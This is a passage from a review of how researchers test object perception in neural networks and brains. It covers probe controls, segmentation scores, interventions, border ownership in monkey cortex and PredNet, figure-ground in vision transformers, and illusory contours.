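The probe's hidden layer improves real accuracy by only 0.1 points but makes the probe much better at memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and real accuracy hardly changed. They therefore favour simple probes. But on the harder task of predicting the grammatical links between words, the more complex probes were the most accurate, so the simple ones missed some of the information in the representation.

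Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the control is unnecessary when a probe is a single linear layer and the test words never appear in training, because memorising the training words would not help.

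Image patches have no fixed vocabulary, so vision researchers need a different control. One option is to shuffle the training labels completely. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), probes trained on shuffled labels for 1,000 categories scored between 0.02% and 0.20% on test images, around the chance level of 0.1%. This helps to rule out faults in the set-up but is little evidence of how powerful the probe is, because no probe could predict the labels of new images after training on labels with no pattern.

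Position is a closer counterpart to word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where success depends partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that has learned only the effect of position does equally well on the shuffled labels. The equivalent control for pairs of patches would shuffle the labels "same" and "different" among pairs separated by the same distance in the same direction.

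Probing an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much a probe can recover without any learning by the model. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a probe on an untrained vision transformer predicted depth with an average error of about 0.107, and pretraining reduced this error by only 23%. The untrained network probably did this well because its patch embeddings include position, which helps predict depth in typical photographs. The gap was even smaller in a chemistry model tested in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), where the untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property.

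Training may have added something to a representation even when a probe scores equally well on trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task that gives each word a random label. The probe therefore seems to have relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

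A feature-similarity baseline checks whether a probe detects more than resemblance. It calls two patches "same object" whenever the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, so it can wrongly match two white patches on different mugs. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) uses this baseline and also repeats each central measurement with three kinds of probe. In one model, same-object scores fell with distance under all three, but by between 0.19 and 0.44 depending on the probe, which suggests that the direction of such an effect is more trustworthy than its size.

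A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that a model does not represent a property. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in a summary of this literature that such a failure means the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network, but it may be present in another form or another layer.

### Six patches in a row

A probe can score well even if the model doesn't represent objects. Suppose three patches lie on one object and three on another. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 are on the same object and 9 are not, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 60% of the time. Real images have an even larger share of different-object pairs, and the same constant answer scores 72.6% on the data of Li and colleagues.

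Suppose the probe answers "same" for neighbouring patches and "different" for all others. It gets four of the five neighbouring pairs right, failing only on patches 3 and 4, where the objects meet. It gets eight of the ten remaining pairs right, failing on patches 1 and 3 and on patches 4 and 6. The probe therefore scores 12 out of 15, or 80%, without using any information about objects.

The remedy is to balance same-object and different-object pairs at each distance. At distance one, the row has four same-object pairs and one different-object pair, so we keep one of each. At distance two, it has two of each, so we keep all four. At greater distances, every pair spans both objects, so we drop those pairs. The neighbour rule classifies three of the six remaining pairs correctly, which is chance level.

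The effect is just as large in photographs. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) measures it by AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so chance is 0.5. On pairs of patches from objects of the same category, proximity alone reached an AUC of 0.79. When the pairs were matched for distance and direction, its AUC fell to chance.

### Reading out segments

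Researchers can also ask whether the internal state divides the image into objects without a trained probe. They may display one patch's attention weights as a map over the image, or cluster the patch embeddings and compare the clusters with outlines that people have drawn. To score such a grouping they often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which corrects for agreement by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

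S is the number of pairs that are together in both the true and the proposed grouping. If T pairs are together in the true grouping, P are together in the proposed one, and there are N pairs in all, then E = TP/N is the number of shared pairs expected by chance, and M = (T + P)/2. A perfect grouping scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

Suppose that a readout wrongly assigns patch 3 to the second object, which gives {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The true grouping puts 6 pairs together. The proposed one puts together 1 pair in the small group and 6 in the large one, so P = 7. Four pairs are together in both: 1 and 2, and the three pairs among patches 4, 5 and 6. Then E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and M = 6.5, so

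ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

The neighbour rule does worse on this measure. It links patch 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3, so the grouping is inconsistent. Joining all the linked patches produces a single group of six.

| Answer | Pairs correct | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair "different" | 60% | 0 |
| Neighbours "same", links joined for the ARI | 80% | 0 |
| {1,2} and {3,4,5,6} | 67% | 0.32 |
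| {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 100% | 1 |

The grouping with one misplaced patch gets fewer pairs right than the neighbour rule, but it comes much closer to the two objects.

A segmentation score depends heavily on which vectors the researchers cluster. *Objects as Addresses* reports that clustering DINOv2's final patch embeddings gave an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.289 on 1,587 photographs with repeated objects. In one attention head, part of each patch's query favours a particular region of the image, and clustering those parts by the same method gave 0.615. The low score on the final embeddings would therefore have been poor evidence that the model does not separate objects. The method needs no trained segmentation network, but the researchers used labelled images to choose the head and set the cluster radius.

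These scores also cover only patches that people had marked as belonging to objects. This "foreground" ARI doesn't measure whether a readout can tell objects from background, and in these experiments the background remained fragmented.

Attention maps need similar care, because patches of one object do not necessarily attend to one another. In nearly every model and dataset in *Objects as Addresses*, attending to the same parts of the image was a better sign that two patches belonged together than attending to each other. A model may group the patches of a mug even if the map shows one of them attending elsewhere.

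### From decodable to organised

To test for organisation, researchers first need a target that features alone do not determine. Huang and colleagues define one using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let Z be the representation, F a list of the features in the scene, and O a list of the objects, each defined by its combination of features. The information about objects beyond that about features is

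I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle, so a plain sum of the features is identical for both. If the two scenes are equally likely, the sum contains 0 bits about which one is present, while a representation that keeps each colour with its shape contains 1 bit.

Huang and colleagues estimate these quantities with probes, and they compare several kinds because a weak probe underestimates I(O; Z). Their definition assumes that no two objects share all their features, so two identical mugs count as distinct only if location is one of the features. *Objects as Addresses* tests this case by pasting identical copies of a zebra into a scene and moving one, to see whether the internal pattern for that copy moves while the pattern for the other stays in place.

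Even with a well-chosen target, an accurate probe does not show what form the representation takes. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on the known result that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a large enough set of random features. In the paper's simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

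Three further tests have been proposed. The first reverses the probe and predicts the embeddings from the properties of the scene. Among wide networks, those properties explained over 99% of the variation in one trained network's embeddings but only about 20% in the untrained network's, though probes recovered the properties almost perfectly from both. The second test checks whether the directions in which the embeddings vary most follow the properties of the scene. The third checks whether a probe trained on one visual style still works on another. Six pretrained vision transformers showed more structure than random features but fell well short of the ideal in which the chosen properties account for most of the variation.

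That ideal is stricter than RPT-2. A model could represent the layout of a desk in a small part of its state and use the rest for texture and lighting. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a faithful but curved encoding would score low. Of their three tests, transfer to a new style is the most relevant to the criterion, because a representation of layout should persist when surface appearance changes.

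### Interventions

Experimenters test whether a model uses information by changing its internal state and observing the effect. In activation patching, they copy part of the state from one run into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied this method to a vision transformer they had trained to count black squares and rectangles. The model counted two objects in an image containing A and B, and one in the same image without B. They then copied the embedding of one image patch from the two-object run into the same layer of the one-object run and let the model finish.

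In early layers, copying the patch with object B changed the answer to 2, as expected. In middle layers, copying the patch with object A also changed the answer to 2, even though A was in both images. That patch must have carried information about the rest of the scene, yet probes could recover the count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer. A probe can therefore decode information that the model does not use, and a state can affect the answer even when a probe recovers little from it.

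The model was small and the images were artificial, so the result shows that such mismatches are possible, but not how common they are. Part of the result also follows from the architecture, since patches in the last layer cannot affect the answer if the classifier takes only the CLS token as input. Even when a patch does affect the answer, that doesn't show what information the patch holds. Copying the rectangle's patch from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

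Ablation removes part of a model's internal state. *From Edges to Depth* removed the one direction, out of 768, from which a probe reads depth. The depth error rose by 165%, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that such a result doesn't show whether the model needs the information, because the state may hold a second copy. Suppose that a state contains the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the value in the state. Performance then collapses if later layers also read the first copy, but is unchanged if they read the second.

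Jiang found this in small sequence models, where a newly trained probe reached the original accuracy after every such deletion he checked. His remedy, which builds on earlier work, is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this procedure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. The procedure removes only information that a linear probe can decode, which is a serious limit for object binding because Li and colleagues decoded same-object information best from products of two embeddings.

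The outcome measured also limits what a test can show. Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five heads most sensitive to continuous outlines and measured the accuracy of a probe. The drop in accuracy was often more specific to intact blobs than the drop after disabling random heads. This suggests that the five heads help to create the decodable information, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

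*Objects as Addresses* measures the effect of editing a patch's query in one attention head. The experimenters changed the query of a patch on one person to favour the region that a patch on another person had favoured. The head's attention moved to the other person, while a random change of the same size left it mostly in place. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit controlled that head but not the network's overall assignment of the patch.

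Experimenters also have to decide where to intervene. *Where To Look?* found that, in the vision-language models it studied, the patches with the most influence on the answer often lay outside the object being asked about. Changing only the object's patches could therefore miss information about it that the model stores elsewhere.

### Comparison with people

A model's representation can be tested against human judgements, which do not depend on an experimenter's choice of labels. Li and colleagues describe a study by Adeli and colleagues in which people judged whether two dots, set at varying distances apart, lay on the same object. Similarity between patch embeddings in self-supervised transformers supported the same kind of grouping. Agreement with people on difficult pairs is more informative than overall accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistakes as people is more likely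 to group in a similar way.

If people take longer to link parts of an object that are farther apart, their visual system may be spreading a signal along the object step by step. A feedforward network has no direct equivalent of reaction time because it passes every image through the same number of layers. Researchers have to use another measure, such as how strongly the network signals that two parts belong to the same object, or use a recurrent network and count its steps.

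Distance can confound this comparison, as it does in the six-patch example. If people respond more slowly to dots that are farther apart, and a model's embeddings become less similar with distance, response times and embedding similarity will correlate even if the model represents no objects. A convincing comparison would hold distance constant and test whether the model still predicts which pairs people find hard.

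## Separating figure from ground

Separating figure from ground, the first of the five requirements, means assigning regions and the boundaries between them to one or the other. Neurophysiologists have found signals for both kinds of assignment in monkey visual cortex, and several tests of artificial networks copy their stimuli.

### Figure signals and border ownership in the brain

Each cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) responds to one small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from these cells in awake macaques trained to look towards the textured square described earlier, or towards a square of dots moving in a different direction from the dots around it. The receptive field can contain the same left-leaning lines whether they belong to the figure or the background, so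 any difference in response must come from what lies outside the receptive field. Almost every cell responded more strongly when the texture belonged to the figure.

The review *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes three phases of signalling in the same V1 cells. About 40 milliseconds after the display appears, the cells signal the orientation of lines. They signal the boundaries of the square 40 milliseconds later, and the square as a figure after another 40 milliseconds. When experimenters removed visual areas beyond V1, the cells still signalled orientation and boundaries but no longer signalled the figure. This is some of the most direct evidence that the figure signal depends on feedback.

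Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt (2000), in *Coding of Border Ownership in Monkey Visual Cortex*, studied boundaries. They recorded from V1 and the higher areas V2 and V4 while showing the same edge as part of different figures. The basic design uses four scenes, each with one square whose side runs through the receptive field:

| Scene | Left of the edge | Right of the edge | Owner of the edge |
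|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light square on the left, dark background | Light | Dark | Left |
| 2. Dark square on the right, light background | Light | Dark | Right |
| 3. Dark square on the left, light background | Dark | Light | Left |
| 4. Light square on the right, dark background | Dark | Light | Right |

Scenes 1 and 2 look identical inside the receptive field, as do scenes 3 and 4. A cell that detects only the edge therefore responds equally to both scenes in a pair. The second pair is needed because the squares in scenes 1 and 2 also differ in brightness, so a cell that merely prefers light squares would respond more to scene 1. That cell would favour the left in the first pair and the right in the second, whereas a border-ownership cell favours the same side in both.

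Researchers summarise the four responses in an index, which is the difference between the totals for left-owned and right-owned edges, divided by the total for all four. Responses of 8, 4, 6 and 2 to scenes 1 to 4 give (8 + 6 − 4 − 2) / 20 = 0.4. The cell that prefers light squares might give 8, 4, 4 and 8, for an index of 0.

Supèr, Romeo and Keil (2010) report in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* that 18% of cells in V1 and 59% in V2 respond selectively to borders. When Zhou and colleagues used more complex displays, some cells kept signalling the correct side and others stopped signalling a side, but few switched to the wrong one. Thus a population of cells signals border ownership, and a single cell can fail on a particular scene.

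### Border ownership in PredNet

Butlin and colleagues cited PredNet, a video-prediction network, as a possible case of organised perception. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) later ran the four-scene test on it in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*.

The network has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each contains units that hold a running representation (R), a prediction made from it (Â), the target of that prediction (A) and the error (E). At each time step the network first updates the representations from the top layer down:

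Rₗ(t) = ConvLSTM(Eₗ(t−1), Rₗ(t−1), Rₗ₊₁(t))

Each layer of PredNet has a ConvLSTM, a convolutional network with a memory. A layer's new state depends on its last error, its last state and the state of the layer above, which PredNet enlarges to match. Layer 0 then predicts the next video frame. Once the frame arrives, the network computes two sets of errors, one for places where the frame was brighter than predicted and one for places where it was darker. It filters and shrinks these errors to form the target for layer 1's own prediction, and so on up to the top layer. Since these steps repeat at every frame, PredNet has algorithmic recurrence.

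The model's training videos came from cameras mounted on cars in Germany, cut into 4,114 sequences of ten frames. Training reduced the error in layer 0 and used no labels for objects or backgrounds.

Ye and colleagues first mapped each unit's receptive field by showing the network grey images with a single white or black pixel. They kept units whose field included the centre of the image and fitted within 20 pixels of it. The test squares were 50 pixels wide with one side through the centre, so no other side fell inside the field. They showed squares at ten orientations for 20 time steps each and averaged the index over orientations. They classed a unit as a border-ownership unit if its average would be unlikely (p < 0.05) if the labels for the owning side were shuffled.

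By chance, 5% of units would pass. Between 20% and 40% of the error units in layers 1 to 3 passed, compared with 8.7% in layer 0. The share of representation units that passed was also well above chance in layers 1 and 2. The size of the index means little here because it depends on an arbitrary baseline that the experimenters added to avoid negative responses. For one unit, the index was 0.0149 with the baseline and 0.68 without it. That unit's response to its non-preferred side was 0.56 times its response to its preferred side, which is within the range found in monkeys.

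Across the population, units kept the same preferred side when the square moved or when its width varied from 10 to 80 pixels, and many did so over a wide range of orientations. The experimenters also showed the central edge with only one other fragment of the square, such as a corner. Fragments on the non-preferred side generally reduced the response more than those on the preferred side, so the signal did not come from one sensitive spot. In the brain, fragments on the preferred side tend to raise the response slightly, whereas in PredNet, fragments on both sides often changed a unit's response in the same direction.

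Border-ownership cells in monkeys signal which side owns an edge, and they keep doing so for hundreds of milliseconds after the evidence has gone. Ye and colleagues tested PredNet for this persistence by showing it a square for four time steps, then replacing it with an edge that divided the whole image in two and could belong to either side. The units continued to respond according to where the square had been. This signal faded more slowly than the same units' responses to simple patterns that had vanished, and it reversed when a square appeared on the opposite side. The persistence requires memory, since a network that processed each frame separately would respond the same way to identical edges.

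Finally, they removed some units by fixing their activity at zero and measured how much worse PredNet predicted videos of moving squares. In most groups of units, removing border-ownership units increased the error more than removing the same number of other units with receptive fields at the centre. The difference remained when the two sets responded at similar overall levels, and also in videos with up to five squares. The network therefore uses these units, but it is less clear whether it uses them for their information about ownership, because they may differ from the other units in other ways.

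The evidence from natural videos is weaker. Border-ownership units in one group (the layer 2 error units) also mattered more than other units in these videos, but the 41 test videos were too few and too varied to repeat the comparison with matched response levels. The selectivity tests also used only grey squares, so they do not show how reliably PredNet assigns the borders of cars and trees.

As a control, Ye and colleagues trained the same architecture on sequences in which every frame was identical. This network had no significant share of border-ownership units, so feedback connections alone were not enough to produce them. The parts of an object usually move together, so knowing which side owns an edge helps to predict the next frame of a real video, whereas a network can reproduce an unchanging frame by copying it. But the control kept the feedback connections, so it does not test whether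 a network without them could also learn border ownership.

### Does segregation need feedback?

The timing of the brain's signals fits more than one mechanism. Zhang and von der Heydt (2010), in *Analysis of the Context Integration Mechanisms Underlying Figure–Ground Organization*, report that distant context affects border-ownership cells as early as 25 milliseconds after activity reaches the cortex. That leaves little time for signals to travel to the highest visual areas and back. Zhou and colleagues likewise inferred that border ownership arises within the visual cortex. However, feedback from a nearby area such as V4 would be fast enough, and would still count as recurrent processing in Lamme's theory. *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, published in 2026, lists feedback and horizontal connections within an area as the two usual explanations.

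Supèr and colleagues doubt that either horizontal connections or feedback explains the figure signal. They argue that horizontal connections are slow and do not reach far enough, and that switching off V2, the main source of feedback to V1, leaves the influence of surroundings on V1 cells intact. But by their own figures, general suppression from the surroundings begins about 7 milliseconds after a cell's first response, while Lamme's figure signal begins after 30 to 60. The suppression could survive without feedback even if the figure signal depends on it, which weakens their second argument.

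Computer models can show which mechanisms would be sufficient. Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019), in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes*, built a recurrent model around "grouping cells", each of which collects evidence from edges arranged roughly in a ring. An edge with light on its left and dark on its right could belong to a light object on the left or a dark object on the right, and the model has a border cell for each possibility. If S is the strength of the edge and g is the grouping cells' support for the left object minus their support for the right one, feedback sets the two border cells to

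left = 2S / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) and right = 2S / (1 + eᵍ)

With S = 1 and no feedback, both border cells have an activity of 1, and the edge is not assigned to either side. If g rises to 2, their activities become about 1.76 and 0.24. The border cells then send this updated activity back to the grouping cells, and the cycle repeats.

The model usually settled after two or three cycles. Hu and colleagues assume that a cycle takes about 10 milliseconds in the brain, so settling would take 20 to 30 milliseconds, close to the delay of about 30 milliseconds found in monkeys. On a standard set of photographs in which people had marked the figure side of each contour, the model chose the correct side 71.5% of the time. People agreed with one another 83.9% of the time, and the best trained system in the comparison scored 74.7%. The recurrent model had fewer than ten adjustable parameters and was not trained.

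Hu and colleagues also compared the model with recordings from V2. They selected the 13 cells, out of 140, that most consistently preferred one side across natural scenes. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model's average similarity to these cells was 0.44, and the cells' similarity to one another was 0.54. Hu and colleagues call the model's performance indistinguishable from the cells', but they treated any difference in means of up to 0.25 as negligible, which is generous when the cells agree with one another at only 0.54. The model explained no more than about a quarter of the explainable variation in these cells' responses. The results show that a few cycles of feedback can assign many natural borders quickly enough, but they do not show that feedback is necessary, because the model's border cells start out equal by design.

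Supèr and colleagues built a model with no feedback or horizontal connections. Its input is a textured square on a textured background, already separated into two maps of 64 by 64 units, one for each texture. Each active first-layer neuron excites the second-layer neuron at the same position and inhibits every second-layer neuron in the same map. A square 16 units wide activates 256 neurons in its map, while the background activates 3,840 in the other. The background's map therefore has much more inhibition, which suppresses its second-layer neurons, while those for the figure still respond. Third-layer neurons receive excitation from one position and inhibition from the position next to it, so they respond at a border only when the figure is on their preferred side.

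The model of Supèr and colleagues in effect treats the texture covering less area as the figure. It failed when figure and background were nearly equal in size, where human perception is also ambiguous, but it would also choose wrongly in a close-up of a mug that fills most of the photograph. The model was not designed for natural images, and its input textures are sorted in advance, so much of the processing is already done.

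*A model of figure ground organization incorporating local and global cues* (Ramenahalli, 2020) applied a richer feedforward model to photographs. The model favours convex and surrounded regions as figure, and also uses local cues such as T-junctions. In the desk photograph, the book's lower edge stops at the side of the mug and forms a T with it. The bar of the T belongs to the object in front and the stem to the one behind. Adding T-junctions and a measure of texture and shading near the border improved the model's accuracy by more than 8.78%. Feedforward processing can therefore separate figure from ground in some natural scenes, at least when a designer supplies the cues.

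### Depth in place of repetition

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, asked whether deeper trained feedforward networks are better at separating objects from their backgrounds. They tested ResNets with 6 to 152 layers. ResNets are convolutional classifiers in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. The test images showed objects from 27 categories on a white background, a typical scene or an unlikely one.

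All the networks recognised objects worst in unlikely scenes, but the gap between unlikely and typical scenes was much smaller for the deepest network than for the shallowest. The 6-layer network even did better with a typical scene than with a plain white background, which suggests that it used the scene to predict the object. Adding noise to the background of an unlikely scene improved recognition, so background features had been interfering with it.

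In another test, the experimenters slid a grey patch across each image and recorded how much the score for the correct category changed. Covering the background changed this score less in deeper networks. The experimenters also trained networks of 6 to 34 layers from scratch on objects with or without their backgrounds. Removing the background sped up early learning in all of them, but the advantage lasted throughout training only in the shallowest and soon disappeared in the deeper ones.

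The background also affected people who saw the images for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Seijdel and colleagues note that people depend less on the background when no mask follows, just as the deepest networks depend on it less than shallower ones. If masking cuts recurrent processing short, extra layers in a network may do some of what extra processing time does in the brain.

Their title overstates these results. A classifier can learn to ignore kitchen features when it scores "mug" without representing the kitchen as lying behind the mug, or the mug's outline as belonging to the mug. The experiments show that deeper networks select object features more effectively, which is useful for segregation but is not the same as assigning regions and borders.

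The link between depth and repetition is easiest to see in the equations. Let hₖ be the network's state after k steps. A recurrent network can update it by

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + f(hₖ)

and a ResNet by

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + fₖ(hₖ)

A ResNet differs from the recurrent network only in that it may use a different function fₖ at each step k. If training made all the fₖ the same, the two would compute the same result. Suppose an edge consists of ten points, the first point's owner is known, and at each step a point copies its neighbour's label. The label reaches the tenth point after nine steps, whether a recurrent network repeats one operation nine times or a feedforward network performs it once in each of nine layers. If the edge had twenty points, the recurrent network could continue for another ten steps, but the feedforward network would have no layers left.

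The feedforward version has algorithmic recurrence only if its nine layers share their weights. An ordinary ResNet learns separate weights for each layer, so it lacks algorithmic recurrence even when its output matches that of a recurrent network. The ResNet's success shows that a task can be done without repeating one operation, but researchers would have to compare its layers directly to find out whether they have learned to do nearly the same thing.

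Seijdel and colleagues also tested CORnets, a related family with feedforward and recurrent members. The change from the feedforward CORnet-Z to the recurrent CORnet-S resembled the change from a 6-layer to an 18-layer ResNet. But CORnet-Z is also shallower than CORnet-S and has a different number of weights, as they acknowledge, so the comparison does not show that recurrence caused the improvement.

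### Figure and ground in vision transformers

The broadest evidence from networks without recurrence comes from *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which tests 25 pretrained transformers, including CLIP, SigLIP 2, masked autoencoders and three generations of DINO. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to label patches as figure or ground in photographs with one dominant object. The best models' probes labelled about 98% of patches correctly, far more than either a rule based only on a patch's position or probes on untrained networks.

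Such a probe might still have learned that fur is usually figure and grass is usually ground. So the researchers kept each object's outline but filled the object and the background with random textures or colours, then tested the same probes without retraining them. In some images they also divided the object into two differently filled halves, so that picking out one uniform region would not be enough. Several models lost no accuracy. Most models trained to recognise object categories became substantially less accurate but still did better than the position rule. This result qualifies the older evidence of texture bias that Butlin and colleagues relied on in 2023.

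Tests with artificial shapes then isolated individual cues. Probes for all the models tended to label a surrounded region as figure, often with almost perfect accuracy, even when the shape was unfamiliar and away from the centre of the image. Most also tended to label the convex side of a curved border as figure. Results for regions with parallel sides were hard to distinguish from what simple rules about size and position would produce, and the probes showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions. Probes trained directly on the symmetrical images identified those regions much better, so the models evidently encode symmetry without linking it strongly to figure and ground.

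Probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but were near chance on the altered images, so their success depended on features that merely accompany figures. Figure-ground information that survived the changes appeared in later layers, while figure-ground information in photographs typically peaked in the middle layers. Standard vision transformers have developed this information without algorithmic recurrence. Lamme's claim may still be right about the brain, but it does not apply to every system that can separate figure from ground.

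These probes show what information can be decoded from the models, but the paper draws no conclusion about whether the models use it. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) describe an intervention that bears on whether a model uses such information, though in a narrower case. They studied BEiT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They showed it black arrowheads with the notch at the back hidden. BEiT tended to fill the hidden area with black, completing a triangle, instead of restoring the notch.

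To trace this preference, they measured how far each part of the network pushed the prediction towards black or white. The balance stayed near zero until the final layer, but one attention head in the first layer consistently pushed it towards black. When they scaled that head's output down to 0.3 of its normal value, the predictions shifted towards the notch, so the head influences how BEiT completes these shapes. It is less certain that the head implements a preference for convex figures, because the notch has black on two of its three sides and a tendency to continue nearby colours would also produce black. The black shape is the figure in either completion, so the experiment tests where the figure's border runs more than which side the border belongs to.

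The probing study leaves border ownership untested for a different reason, because it excludes every patch that contains both figure and ground, which is where the borders lie. The four-scene design would suit a transformer well. The patch containing the middle of the edge has the same pixels and position in scenes 1 and 2, so its initial embedding is identical in both. Any later difference must come from attention to other patches. Experimenters could then check whether that difference follows the owning side when the contrast reverses, and whether removing it changes what the model does.

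## Grouping parts and completing contours

A model could assign every visible edge in the desk photograph to the correct side and still represent the two stretches of the book's lower edge as separate pieces, which grouping would join. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists described regularities in how people group what they see. Researchers now use figures from this tradition to test artificial networks.

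### The grouping rules

Most of these tests concern four rules. People group elements that lie close together (proximity) and elements that share a colour, shape or size (similarity). They treat elements along a smooth line or curve, such as the two stretches of the book's edge, as one contour (continuity). They fill the gaps in an incomplete outline and perceive a whole shape (closure).

The Gestalt psychologists considered these rules innate. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) point out that the statistics of natural images justify many of them, so a network could learn the rules from photographs.

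A transformer's architecture may also help it group parts. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) suggests that self-attention favours grouping by similarity, because patches with similar vectors exchange more information, and that a common way of encoding position favours grouping by proximity. This interpretation holds only in part, because training can shape the queries and keys so that similar patches give each other little weight.

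### The Kanizsa figure and its controls

Experimenters often use a four-sided version of the Kanizsa triangle. Four black discs, each with its inward-facing quarter cut out, mark the corners of an illusory square. The pixels in the gaps between the discs match the rest of the background.

A network might respond as if a square were present only because it detects four right-angled corners. The usual control rotates the discs in place, which keeps the same parts and amount of black, but the cut-outs no longer line up and people see no square. If a network treats the two figures alike, the test provides no evidence that it groups the discs.

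A difference between the figures is harder to interpret, because rotating a disc also changes the direction of its edges. A detector for corners that open to the lower right would respond to the upper-left disc only in the aligned figure, even if the model did no grouping. A stricter test is to measure the response in the gap between two discs, where the pixels are identical in both figures, so any difference in response must come from elsewhere in the image.

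In monkeys, about a third of the neurons in visual area V2 respond to illusory contours, but only a very small share of those in V1 do, according to the review in *Abutting Grating Illusion* (2022). The responses in V2 are also stronger and earlier. Feedforward signals reach V1 before V2, so the later response in V1 suggests that V1 receives the illusory contour through feedback.

### Illusory contours in artificial networks

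In *Deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours*, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet, a feedforward classifier. According to Kim and colleagues, Baker's team replaced the network's output layer with a single unit and trained that unit to distinguish fat rectangles from thin ones. The network could then classify illusory rectangles as well as real ones.

To find out which pixels AlexNet relied on, Baker and colleagues added random noise to the images and worked out where the noise changed the network's answer. When people do this task, noise along the missing edges affects their answers, so the method reveals the illusory contour. Noise along those edges did not affect AlexNet's answers. The network relied on the orientation of the discs instead, according to Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*.

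PredNet, the recurrent video-prediction network, gave a more positive result. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames*, showed it four circles for ten time steps, followed by a test figure for another ten. They compared each group of units' response to the illusory figure, Rᵢ, with its response to rotated discs, Rᵣ:

index = (Rᵢ − Rᵣ) / (Rᵢ + Rᵣ)

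The error units in layer 1 had an index of 0.14, which means they responded about a third more strongly to the illusion. The index for one monkey's V1 and V2 cells ranged from 0.11 to 0.31. PredNet's first layer also began responding to the illusory square one time step later than to a square drawn with lines.

The evidence is less consistent across units. PredNet's representation units had indices of only 0.04 and 0.03. A second index compared the illusion with an "amodal" figure, in which the square appears partly hidden. In each of six groups of units, only one of the two indices was significantly above zero. Pang and colleagues also object that the units may respond to the inward-facing corners rather than to the contours between them.

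Pang and colleagues designed their own experiment to address this. Their network has three encoding layers, and each layer above the first sends a prediction back to the layer below. At every time step, a layer with feedback from above updates its state eₙ by

eₙ(t+1) = 0.2F + 0.1P + 0.7eₙ(t) − 0.1G

F is the input from the layer below and P is the prediction from the layer above. G is a correction that improves the layer's own prediction of the layer below. Removing P turns off the feedback while leaving the rest of the network in place.

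They first trained the network to reconstruct small photographs. They then trained it to distinguish real squares from sets of four randomly rotated discs, leaving out the two arrangements in which the cut-outs all faced inwards or all faced outwards. The table gives the average probability of "square" that the network assigned to these two arrangements.

| Network | Real square | All outwards | All inwards (illusion) |
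|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward classifier | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Feedback network, first step | 0.981 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Feedback network, after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.201 | 0.478 |

Feedback also made the network more likely to answer "square" for outward-facing discs, which create no illusion. The feedforward classifier's near-zero scores don't show that it failed to represent the contour, because people who see the illusion also know that no real square is present, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge.

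Their measurements in the gaps are better evidence. They had the network reconstruct the image from its first layer and compared the brightness just inside and just outside the missing edges. They expected the illusory square to look darker when the discs were light on a dark background, so they reversed the sign of the difference for those images. The difference was about 0.02 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square, but it was five to ten times the difference for the control figures. It disappeared when they removed the feedback, and networks trained without feedback did not produce it.

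The effect also depended on training with natural images. When Pang and colleagues trained the network only on squares and discs, it treated inward- and outward-facing discs alike. The experiment therefore shows that feedback carrying predictions learned from photographs can produce an illusory contour. Feedback was also necessary in this architecture, but the experiment does not show whether other architectures need it.

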